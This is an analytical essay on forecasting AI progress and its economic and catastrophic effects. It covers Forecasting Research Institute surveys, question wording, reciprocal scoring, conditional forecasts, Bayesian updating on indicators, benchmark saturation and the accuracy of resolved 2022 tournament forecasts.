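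Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey whose scenario descriptions alone ran to more than two pages. David Mathers, one of the forecasters, said he had mixed up the two questions. Some of the answers behind the 23% may therefore be probabilities rather than vote shares, and nobody can now tell which.

FRI asked about votes because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but FRI can count votes and reward whoever predicted them best. Karger added that some panelists may be too stubborn to change their minds whatever happens, but that their predictions of their colleagues' answers are still useful. He also said that the error did not greatly affect the report's five main findings, each of which rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted that last point, but replied that one question cannot separate a panelist's view of AI from her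 view of the panel. Someone who expects half the votes to go to "rapid" may think rapid progress has a 50% chance, or may think her colleagues will answer at random.

titotal suggested asking for each panelist's own probabilities first, then for the chance that each scenario will get the most votes, and then for the share of the panel that would agree with her if progress were rapid. FRI could score at least the second answer in 2030, and planners could use the first immediately. Until FRI asks something like this, the 23% is best read as a forecast about the panel. Even the gap between experts and superforecasters may partly reflect different opinions of how the panel will vote.

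### How slow is slow?

Bouchard had first objected to the slow scenario itself, which she called "either nearly AGI or AGI outright". She thought it was a strange choice for the scenario with the least progress. She later pointed out that Metaculus's median forecast for a reliable household robot was mid-2032, while the slow scenario had robots loading dishwashers in some homes by the end of 2030.

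One of the report's authors replied that panelists had to choose the best match, so the slow scenario also covered anything slower. He added that others had made the opposite complaint, that the slow scenario had already come true by 2025. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to FRI, thought that existing systems already came close to most of the abilities in it. He also argued that if the floor had been far too high, the panel would have put more than 28% on it. Bouchard answered that a majority for "slow" could also have been read as showing that the wording had done no harm. She was right that the effect of a question's wording can't be measured from one version alone. To measure it, FRI would have to give a random half of the panel a version with a lower floor.

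The dispute affects how to read the 28%. Someone who agrees with Bouchard would take "slow" to cover anything from a complete stall to systems far better than those of 2025, while someone who thinks the slow scenario has already happened would take it to mean hardly any further progress. Two panelists could therefore agree entirely about 2030 and still give different answers because they disagree about the present. A list with "moderate" in the middle may draw people towards that option, on top of the pull towards an even split described earlier.

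Later progress has been uneven. By February 2026 METR's estimate for software was about 12 hours, so the coding part of the slow scenario looked close to met, although METR's tasks are not freelance jobs. That estimate does not cover the robots, and panelists in 2030 will have to decide how much each part counts. FRI tested versions of the question with a section on current abilities but left it out to keep the survey short. A fourth scenario, in which AI hardly improves after 2025, would have added a paragraph but let planners see how much of the 28% was for a stall.

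### One in twenty or one in 15 million

The form of the question matters even more for very small probabilities. In a survey of the public that FRI published in 2023, the median probability given for human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percent. When they answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. Bouchard cited this 750,000-fold difference in her dispute with FRI.

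Pooling can't resolve a gap this large. The mean of the two answers is 2.5%, while the geometric mean of their odds is about 1 in 17,000. We also don't know which answer is closer to the truth. People answering in percent may treat 1% as the smallest available answer, while people shown a list of rare accidents may assume that every disaster on the form must be rare. FRI changed the scale and added the examples at the same time, so we can't tell from the comparison which mattered more.

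An FRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, said that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee thought it had probably affected the tournament's experts and superforecasters less, because most of the experts had already formed views on these risks and the superforecasters were more used to probabilities. That is plausible, but only a similar comparison among experts could confirm it. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karger said that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

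A reader commenting on *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts* proposed 1-in-X scales and comparisons between events. An organiser could ask whether an AI disaster is more or less likely than a pandemic to kill a million people in the next ten years, and then move up or down a list of events with known frequencies. She would have to vary the list between respondents because its items could influence their answers, as the lightning did.

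Better incentives may help too. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, describes a 2025 study of low-probability events by Pavel Atanasov and colleagues, who found that people were more accurate when scored on how close they came to the group's combined forecast than when not scored at all. Brier scores based on real outcomes improved accuracy by about as much.

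### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check soon

A reward that arrives in 2050 will not persuade many people to work hard on a forecast today. When the forecast is about a disaster, a delayed reward can also encourage dishonesty. Lehmann gives the example of an adviser whose firm will pay her at the end of the quarter for an accurate estimate of its chance of going bankrupt. If the firm goes bankrupt, she gets nothing, so her best strategy is to say the chance is zero. Someone forecasting a global catastrophe has the same incentive to understate the risk.

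Organisers can instead pay people now for agreeing with one another. The simplest version rewards two people for giving the same answer, which can discourage them from sharing what only they know. In Lehmann's example, a player who recognises a picture of an Iberian lynx will write "lynx", because her partner probably won't know the exact species. The *Bayesian truth serum*, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, tries to bring out this private knowledge. Each person answers and predicts how others will answer, and answers that prove more common than the group predicted earn a bonus. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 of these methods and could not yet recommend any for practical use because the evidence that they work was sparse and weak, largely because participants cannot respond to incentives they do not understand.

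Reciprocal scoring divides forecasters into two groups and scores each person by how close her forecast comes to the other group's median. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) conceded in *Reciprocal Scoring* that everyone could score well with little effort. Suppose three forecasters have to estimate deaths from pandemics over the next century. Their answers would match if they all said zero, all copied 100 million from a quick search, or all arrived at 500 million through serious modelling. But if the others know that one of them always does the modelling, they have to do it too in order to match her.

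The same forecasters might hold back private information, as the lynx expert did. Karger and colleagues recommended large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people in the other group has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%.

In a test of reciprocal scoring, 1,284 people recruited online answered ten questions that resolved within four weeks, on topics such as the weather, share prices and Covid cases. One group competed for prizes based on real outcomes, another for prizes based on closeness to a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and a third had no incentive to be accurate. On the main measure, where lower is better, their median scores were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34 respectively. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than scoring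 by outcomes but still better than no scoring.

Lehmann points out that this differed slightly from the proposed method, because participants predicted the forecasts of a separate panel of superforecasters rather than one another's. They may simply have assumed that the superforecasters would be close to the truth. That was a safe assumption for forecasts four weeks ahead, but there is much less reason to make it for forecasts about AI in 2050.

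Reciprocal scoring fails when both groups make the same mistake. Suppose the true chance of an AI disaster is 10%, but both groups have read the same reassuring papers and settle on 1%. A forecaster who believes 10% and says so is scored against the other group's 1% and gets a squared error of 81, measured in percentage points, while one who says 1% gets zero. The accurate forecaster gets the worse score, so she will learn to say 1%. The mathematical model that Karger and colleagues used to defend the method excludes this case because it assumes that each forecaster's information is independent and centred on the truth.

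Their answer was to recruit forecasters with strong records, whom others would expect to be unbiased. Those records come mostly from short-term questions, so they would not reveal a shared mistake about the next 25 years. In *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock proposed such measures as a supplement to scoring against real outcomes. An organiser could follow that advice by pairing every long-range question with a few that resolve within months. If both groups miss in the same direction on the short-term questions, she has reason to doubt their agreement on the long-range one.

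## Conditional forecasts and early indicators

A finance ministry that gives rapid AI progress a 14% chance still needs to know what growth and employment would look like if it happened. *Conditional forecasts* estimate such outcomes by assuming that a particular scenario comes true. They also let a planner check her scenario weights for consistency and revise them as news arrives.

### Adding up the scenarios

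If exactly one of three scenarios must come true, the weights and the conditional forecasts fix the overall forecast. The *law of total probability* gives the sum:

P(event) = P(slow) × P(event | slow) + P(moderate) × P(event | moderate) + P(rapid) × P(event | rapid).

Suppose a planner gives slow, moderate and rapid progress probabilities of 40%, 45% and 15%, and puts the chance of unemployment above 8% at 5%, 10% and 40% in those scenarios. By the law of total probability, her overall chance of unemployment above 8% should be 2% + 4.5% + 6%, or 12.5%. If she has separately told her minister 25%, she has to change at least one of her seven numbers. The law doesn't determine which one, and even consistent numbers may all be wrong.

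Averages follow the same rule, so expected growth is the weighted sum of expected growth in each scenario. Medians don't always follow it. If there is a 60% chance that growth will be exactly 2% and a 40% chance that it will be exactly 10%, the overall median is 2%, but the weighted sum of the scenario medians is 5.2%. The overall median must still fall within the range of the scenario medians. If growth has at least an even chance of reaching 2% in every scenario, it has at least an even chance of doing so overall.

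A group's average forecasts can be inconsistent with one another even when each member's forecasts are consistent. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) describes two imaginary forecasters. One gives rapid progress a 40% chance, and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. The other gives it a 10% chance, and expects growth of 6% and 2.4%. Weighting each forecaster's growth rates by their probabilities gives overall forecasts of 4.4% and 2.8%, which average 3.6%. Averaging the probabilities and growth rates across the two forecasters first gives 25% × 7% + 75% × 2.2%, or 3.4%. The results differ because the forecaster who thinks rapid progress is more likely also expects higher growth if it happens.

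### What economists expected

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked several groups for scenario weights and forecasts of the American economy. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy organisations), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the invited experts finished it. Prizes went to the best written explanations, so participants had no financial incentive to forecast accurately.

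The scenarios were LEAP's slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. This time, respondents estimated the chance that each scenario would get the most votes from a panel of experts. titotal had recommended this kind of question. It produces probabilities instead of vote shares, but the answers still depend on how a future panel will vote. The question showed respondents LEAP's earlier averages of 30%, 48% and 22%, which may have pulled their answers towards the moderate scenario.

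| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| AI experts | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| Public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

Respondents then forecast growth, employment and other outcomes, first overall and then under each scenario. The next table shows the economists' median forecasts and a weighted sum to test them. Growth is the annual average over five years. The participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% in January 2025.

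| Outcome | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Weighted sum | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Growth, 2045–2049 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| Participation, start of 2030 | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% | 60.8% | 61.0% |
| Participation, start of 2050 | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% | 57.6% | 58.3% |

For 2025–2029, the probability-weighted average of the growth forecasts is 0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 = 2.47, almost exactly the economists' overall forecast. The largest gap in the table, 0.7 points for participation in 2050, could easily arise because the forecasts are medians, and a weighted average of conditional medians need not equal the overall median.

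The growth test is easy to pass because the conditional forecasts are so close together. If the economists had moved all their weight on moderate progress to rapid progress, raising the latter to 61%, the weighted sum would have risen only to 2.8%. Someone who expected 20% growth under rapid progress and still forecast 2.5% overall would fail the test, but it can't show whether the right weight on rapid progress is 5% or 30%.

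The forecasts are modest for a world in which AI outperforms the best human workers. The economists' median growth forecast under rapid progress was below the 4.06% a year that the American economy averaged from 1951 to 1973. Economists most often attributed the modest growth they expected to the slow and uneven spread of new technology, as happened with electricity and personal computers. They also mentioned shortages of power and chips, an ageing population and trade wars. Under rapid progress, AI experts expected growth of 5.3% by the late 2040s, and superforecasters expected 4.0%.

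The economists who answered were younger, less often cited and more often European than those invited, and only two came from the group of well-known economists. Karger and colleagues therefore gave more weight to respondents from under-represented experience levels and continents. This lowered the growth forecast for 2045–2049 under rapid progress from 4.0% to 3.5%, and the 2050 participation forecast from 58% to 55%. The participation rate was 62% in February 2026, so the reweighting increased the forecast fall from four points to seven.

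### Checking each person's numbers

Karger and colleagues also checked individual answers for inconsistencies. One check compared each person's overall forecast with the weighted sum of their conditional forecasts, assuming that means and medians were equal. As published, it flagged a gap only if it was more than five times the overall forecast. Someone who forecast 2.5% growth would pass unless their other answers implied growth above 15% or below −10%. Someone who forecast a participation rate of 61% could not fail, because the implied rate would have to exceed 366%.

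A stricter check required the overall median to lie between the scenario medians. The researchers invited the economists, AI experts and superforecasters whose answers broke this rule to revise them. They then dropped the forecasts that still failed, which removed 3 of the 69 economists from the 2030 growth results and 5 from the 2050 results. They did not contact members of the public, and dropped more than a quarter of the public's growth forecasts. The revisions and exclusions together lowered the economists' 2030 growth forecast under rapid progress from 3.5% to 3.3%.

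Some of the other flags marked disagreement with the group. The researchers contacted respondents who expected faster AI progress to push an outcome in the opposite direction from more than 85% of participants, and told them they need not change an answer they believed. The message may still lead an economist with an unusual but consistent view to move towards the majority, and the survey would then understate disagreement.

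### Disagreement about the economy

Cunningham argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic future mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. To test this, Karger and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to each economist's forecasts, pooled the distributions, and calculated how much of the total variance came from differences between scenarios and how much remained within each scenario. They then separated each economist's own uncertainty from disagreement between economists. The results for growth in 2025–2029 were as follows.

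| Source of the spread | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

On this measure, disagreement about the economy was about fifty times as important as disagreement about AI progress. A quarter of the economists gave rapid progress a probability of 6.7% or less, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. That difference changes an overall growth forecast by only about 0.13 percentage points, because growth under rapid progress is about one point higher than in the other two scenarios. By contrast, the middle half of the economists' growth forecasts under rapid progress ran from 2.9% to 4.5%, a range of 1.6 points.

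The method exaggerates the contrast somewhat. Respondents gave full ranges only for the overall forecast and the rapid scenario, so the researchers had to merge slow and moderate progress into one category. Two economists who disagreed only about whether progress would be slow or moderate would therefore count as disagreeing about economics. A rough calculation from the medians suggests that this could explain about a fifth of the disagreement within the merged category, which is too little to reverse the finding. Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that respondents may have imagined different worlds for the same scenario. Most who departed from the scenario descriptions assumed faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics, so the researchers thought the effect was limited.

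Merging the scenarios also exposed contradictions that the earlier checks had missed. For some respondents, no distribution for the merged category could fit the rest of their answers, because its variance would have had to be negative. This was true of 7% of economists for growth in 2030, 16% for growth in 2050, and about 40% of the public for both years. Some of these respondents may have held consistent beliefs that did not fit the bell curve the researchers used.

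"Economics" here includes how quickly firms adopt AI, because the scenarios describe only what AI can do. Someone who expects highly capable systems that few firms use is therefore optimistic about AI but pessimistic about the economy. Learning today whether AI progress would be rapid would remove only about 5% of the variance in the growth forecast. For budget planning, evidence about adoption may be more useful than another forecast of AI's abilities.

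### Catastrophes and cybercrime

The scenarios matter far more for forecasts of disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers LEAP's ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The table shows the median expert's answers.

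| By the end of | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 | 0.9 points |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 | 4 points |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 | 8 points |

The Forecasting Research Institute summarised this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is right for the two later dates but not for 2030. The ratio and the difference also move in opposite directions. A government deciding how much to spend on prevention should look mainly at the difference, since one extra percentage point of risk adds the same number of expected deaths whether the baseline is 0.08% or 5%.

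The yearly hazards implied by these forecasts explain the changing ratio. Under rapid progress, the hazard is about 0.2% a year until 2050 and 0.1% a year after that. Under slow progress, it is below 0.02% a year until 2030, rises to nearly 0.05%, and then falls back to about 0.02%. That makes sense if dangerous systems arrive later under slow progress. However, the forecasts are medians of separate answers, so perhaps no single expert believes this sequence.

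Experts also estimated the chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause. Under rapid progress, the medians for 2100 were 15% from any cause and 10% from AI, which leaves about 5% for everything else. Under slow progress, the median expert attributed roughly 30% of the total risk to AI. If the risk from AI is 2%, the total is nearly 7%, which again leaves about 5%. The experts therefore seem to have changed their estimates of the risk from AI between the scenarios but not from other causes, such as pandemics or nuclear war, as a consistent forecaster might.

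Respondents thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters both thought that if such an event happened by then, there was a 50% chance it would happen by 2035 and a 25% chance it would happen by 2031. For the experts, multiplying these figures gives unconditional probabilities of about 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031.

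The superforecasters were less worried than the experts about extinction in FRI's earlier tournament, but more worried about these smaller events. The two groups may agree that AI will cause serious accidents but disagree about whether they can grow into catastrophes. Some respondents in the ninth survey expected early disasters to prompt protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

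For cybercrime, the gap between the scenarios widens over time. Victims reported nearly $21 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025, up from $10.3 billion in 2022.

| Year | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion | 1.24 |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion | 1.43 |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | 1.52 |

These forecasts look low against the recent record. Reported losses grew by about 27% a year from 2022 to 2025. At that rate, they would reach about $87 billion in 2031, well above the median forecast even for rapid progress. Growth may slow as banks and companies improve their defences, but the forecast for slow progress would require growth to fall by about half, to 14% a year. However, experts gave a one in four chance of losses of $93 billion or more under rapid progress.

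### Conditions and causes

A conditional forecast describes what a planner should expect if she learns that a scenario has come true, not what would happen if she made it come true. In the cybercrime forecasts, for example, experts expected losses in 2026 to be $6 billion higher if AI progress by 2030 was rapid. Events in 2030 cannot cause crimes in 2026, but a world on course for rapid progress probably already has better AI in 2026, which criminals can use.

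A common cause can make forecasts of an outcome differ depending on whether an event happens, even when the event has no effect on the outcome. Suppose peaceful trade and a trade war between the United States and China are equally likely. Under peaceful trade, chips are plentiful, rapid AI progress has a 30% chance, and growth is 3.5%. In a trade war, rapid progress has a 5% chance and growth is 1.5%. In both cases, growth is the same whether or not AI progress is rapid. Someone who learned only that progress had been rapid would infer an 86% chance that trade had been peaceful and forecast growth of 3.2%. Someone who learned that it had not been rapid would infer a 42% chance of peaceful trade and forecast growth of 2.3%, almost one percentage point lower.

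That is about the size of the gap in the economists' forecasts. Their written reasons suggest that they expected AI to raise productivity, so common causes are unlikely to explain the whole gap, but the answers don't show how much of it they explain. Karger and colleagues' estimate of job losses has the same problem. They subtracted the 2.8-point fall in participation under slow progress from the seven-point fall under rapid progress, and applied the remaining 4.2 points to about 270 million adults. That gives roughly 11 million people, which they rounded to 10 million jobs lost to AI. They warned that this is not a clean estimate of AI's effect, because the two worlds differ in more than AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a shorter summary of the study, repeats the 10 million figure without the warning.

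Conditional forecasts can also overstate the benefits of faster AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and 1.65 million if it is slow. AI may well help to find treatments, but a rich and peaceful world would also have more money for both data centres and clinics. Speeding up AI in a poor and divided world might therefore save fewer lives than the difference between the two forecasts suggests.

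A government considering whether to slow or subsidise AI needs to know what would happen if AI changed while trade, wealth and politics stayed the same. The economists' study asked this kind of question about policies, telling respondents to estimate each policy's effect in isolation and to ignore the conditions that might lead a government to adopt it. The economists estimated that a retraining programme would raise the 2030 participation rate by half a percentage point overall and by one percentage point under rapid AI progress.

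Both kinds of answer are hard to check. The economists put an 86% chance on the panel choosing slow or moderate progress in 2030, in which case nobody can score the forecasts for rapid progress. Language models can answer conditional questions in bulk, but forecasts whose conditions aren't met would still go unscored.

### Questions that resolve early

Planners who must act before a scenario plays out need early signs of which one is coming. In their 2020 essay *A Better Crystal Ball*, Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed using *question clusters* to combine scenario planning with forecasting. Planners write their scenarios, then choose several questions for each one that will resolve soon and whose answers would be more likely in that scenario than in the others. Forecasters assign probabilities to the questions and revise them as news comes in. Together, the questions in a cluster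 can show which way events are moving, though no single question represents a whole scenario.

A cluster of questions about rapid AI progress might include whether AI will complete most week-long software jobs by the end of 2027, whether a household robot that needs no supervision will be on sale by 2028, and whether a drug designed without human scientists will enter trials by 2029. If forecasters raise the first probability while the other two stay low, the planner learns that software is advancing faster than robotics or biology, which a single weight on the "rapid" scenario would not show.

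FRI builds *conditional trees* by starting with a question about the distant future, such as whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and working backwards. Interviewers ask specialists which earlier events would change their minds about it, then turn the answers into precise questions. Forecasters estimate the probability of each event and the probability of extinction if that event happens. Later events can branch from earlier ones, so a forecaster may give one probability of extinction after a serious accident and another if governments also fail to respond to it.

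The best question is often not the one with the most dramatic answer. Suppose a forecaster gives an AI catastrophe by 2100 a 5% chance. She thinks that one event has a 1% chance of happening and would raise her forecast to 20%. Another has a 50% chance, and would move her forecast to 8% if it happened and to 2% if it didn't. A simple measure of usefulness is the average squared change in her forecast, which for an event with chance p is

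p(1 − p) × (forecast if yes − forecast if no)².

This comes to 0.0002 for the dramatic event and 0.0009 for the ordinary one, so the ordinary event is about four times as useful. If her probabilities are right, each figure is also how much learning the answer should improve her Brier score. The dramatic event would be important if it happened, but 99 times in 100 it won't happen, and she will learn almost nothing.

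### Updating the weights

Once an indicator resolves, the planner can revise her weights with Bayes's rule. She multiplies each scenario's weight by the probability she had given the observed outcome in that scenario, then rescales the results to total 100%. For example, she might start with the economists' rounded weights of 39% for slow progress, 47% for moderate and 14% for rapid. She might also think that AI has a 10% chance of completing most week-long software jobs by the end of 2027 if progress is slow, 40% if it is moderate and 80% if it is rapid.

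| Scenario | Weight before | Chance of the indicator | Product | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 39% | 10% | 3.9% | 12% |
| Moderate | 47% | 40% | 18.8% | 55% |
| Rapid | 14% | 80% | 11.2% | 33% |
| Total | 100% | | 33.9% | 100% |

By the law of total probability, the products add up to the overall chance of the indicator, 34%. The planner can check this figure by asking separate forecasters how likely the indicator is. If they say 70%, either her scenario weights or her estimates of the indicator's chance under each scenario need another look. If the indicator fails to appear, the same method gives weights of 53%, 43% and 4%. Planners tend to forget this update because nobody reports that a deadline has passed without the indicator appearing.

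The answer depends heavily on chances that the planner had to guess.

| Assumed chances (slow, moderate, rapid) | Weights if it happens (slow, moderate, rapid) | Rapid if it doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 40%, 80% | 12%, 55%, 33% | 4% |
| 10%, 20%, 80% | 16%, 38%, 46% | 4% |
| 10%, 70%, 80% | 8%, 69%, 23% | 5% |
| 20%, 40%, 60% | 22%, 54%, 24% | 9% |
| 30%, 60%, 90% | 22%, 54%, 24% | 3% |

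Lowering only the indicator's chance under moderate progress raises the updated weight on rapid progress from 23% to 46%. The moderate scenario starts with the most weight, so a good indicator of rapid progress has to be unlikely under moderate progress as well as under slow progress. The last two rows give the same weights if the indicator occurs, because those weights depend only on the ratios between the chances.

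Several indicators can mislead a planner who treats them as independent. If three indicators with chances of 10%, 40% and 80% all happen, multiplying them together raises the weight on rapid progress to 70%. If all three reflect the same new model, the second and third add no information and the weight should still be 33%. Clusters of questions about AI will usually fall between these extremes.

No set of AI scenarios has resolved, so there is no track record for estimating how likely an indicator event is under each scenario. The planner can at least write down estimates before the indicator resolves. Otherwise, someone who already believes in slow progress can decide afterwards that the event was always likely under slow progress.

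In February 2026, LEAP put a shorter version of the economists' questions to its own panel. The median economist there gave rapid progress a 20% probability, against 10% in the longer study. Karger and colleagues point out that the two panels contained different people, so the difference may not reflect an update at all. An update from 10% to 20% would require evidence about 2.25 times as likely under rapid progress as under the alternatives. The growth forecast under rapid progress hardly differed, at 3.0% against 3.3%, as one would expect if economists had learned something about AI but nothing new about the economy.

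### Indicators that run out

METR's task horizon is probably the most closely watched indicator of AI progress. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human takes, that AI completes half the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a LEAP survey that asked for forecasts of both the task horizon and the arrival date of the rapid scenario.

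The measure had nearly reached its limit by the spring of 2026. METR rated an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", and warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The software jobs in LEAP's slow scenario take a person eight hours, and those in the moderate scenario take up to five days, or about 40 working hours. METR's tasks can therefore help show that software has passed the slow scenario's level, but not whether progress is moderate or rapid, because a model with a horizon of 20 hours and one with a horizon of 200 would both be rated "at least 16 hours".

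METR can add longer tasks, but changing the task set may also change the time horizons measured for old models. The economists' survey gave GPT-5's horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes, the figure current in August 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put it at 3 hours 34 minutes, and a correction by METR in March lowered recent models' values by up to 20%. If a planner's indicator was a horizon of at least three hours for GPT-5, she would have recorded a miss in December and a hit in January for the same model. She needs to specify the version of the test as well as the threshold.

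Other benchmarks have saturated, meaning that the best systems score too close to 100% for further progress to show. When the research organisation Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. LEAP's scenarios are set more than four years after that, so the tier can provide no more evidence about which of them is coming.

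A saturated benchmark may not be much evidence of rapid progress. People build benchmarks that current systems fail but that better ones might pass, so a new benchmark has a fair chance of saturating within a few years even if progress is slow. Suppose a planner gives rapid progress a 14% chance, and puts the chance of saturation at 60% under slow progress, 80% under moderate and 95% under rapid. Seeing the benchmark saturate would raise her probability of rapid progress only to 18%. The speed at which scores rose would tell her more, but only if she had estimated beforehand how fast they would rise in each scenario.

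Political indicators can fail because of their wording. In the ninth LEAP survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count this because both models had already been released. A ministry that had tied a policy to this indicator would not have had to act, although most of what it was watching for had happened.

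Economic indicators won't saturate as soon, but growth is too noisy to be a very useful early indicator. Economists' forecast ranges for growth in 2025–2029 were 1.0% to 4.0% overall and 1.2% to 5.5% under rapid progress, so most growth rates would fit either. A rough calculation from the study's pooled forecasts suggests that even five years of 4% growth would raise the probability of rapid progress only from 14% to about 18%.

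The share of working hours in which people use generative AI looks like a more promising early indicator. The economists' median forecasts for 2030 were 8% under slow progress, 13% under moderate and 24% under rapid, compared with about 3% in 2024. This share measures adoption, which the scenarios leave out, but much of the economists' disagreement was about adoption. The differences would still be small at first. If use grew at a steady rate in each scenario, the shares in 2027 would be about 5%, 7% and 9%, and a survey margin of error of two points would make it hard to distinguish even slow progress from rapid.

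## What resolved forecasts about AI show

Several hundred people made near-term forecasts about AI between 2022 and 2025, and enough of the questions have now resolved to compare those forecasts with events. The oldest set comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which FRI ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 superforecasters and domain experts barely changed their minds about threats to humanity after four months of debate. They also answered shorter-range questions, so FRI could later check whether the people who did well on those held particular views about the long run.

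### The 2022 tournament

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results that later happened. Three were scores on tests of language models: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (reading long passages). The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025.

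| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Forecasters can give a low probability to something that happens without having made a mistake, but four such results in a row look bad. If the results had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 32,000 according to the superforecasters' forecasts and 1 in 500 according to the experts'. But general improvement in language models drove all four, so they were not independent. The chance of all four can't exceed the chance of the least likely one, so the superforecasters' forecasts imply a chance of at most 2.3% for the set, and the experts' at most 8.6%. Someone who had trusted the groups equally should now favour the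 experts on AI progress by a little under four to one if the four results count as a single event, and by 65 to one if they count as four separate ones. The first figure is probably more accurate.

Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. In both fields, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. FRI's report *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) found that the two groups were about equally accurate over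 all 38 questions.

Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median did slightly better than the no-change rule, though not convincingly, and did not beat the trend rule. The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Their accuracy offers little reassurance to a planner worried about shocks, because a rule that always forecasts no change will miss every shock.

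FRI also compared each participant's short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-run risk and found correlations close to zero. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site, the median expert in the tournament gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The experts were less wrong about AI progress, but the data don't indicate whether their extinction estimates are more or less accurate than the superforecasters'.

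They don't rule out a connection either. A score on 38 questions, many with shared causes, is a noisy measure of skill. If only a fifth of the variation in scores reflected real differences in skill, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and views on risk would appear in the data as about 0.13. A study of 169 people would fail to detect a correlation that small more than half the time.

The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters only very slightly, by 99 to 91.

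### Forecasts that were too slow

LEAP, FRI's repeated survey, began in the summer of 2025, so few of its questions have resolved. One early result concerns LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. In November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33%. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

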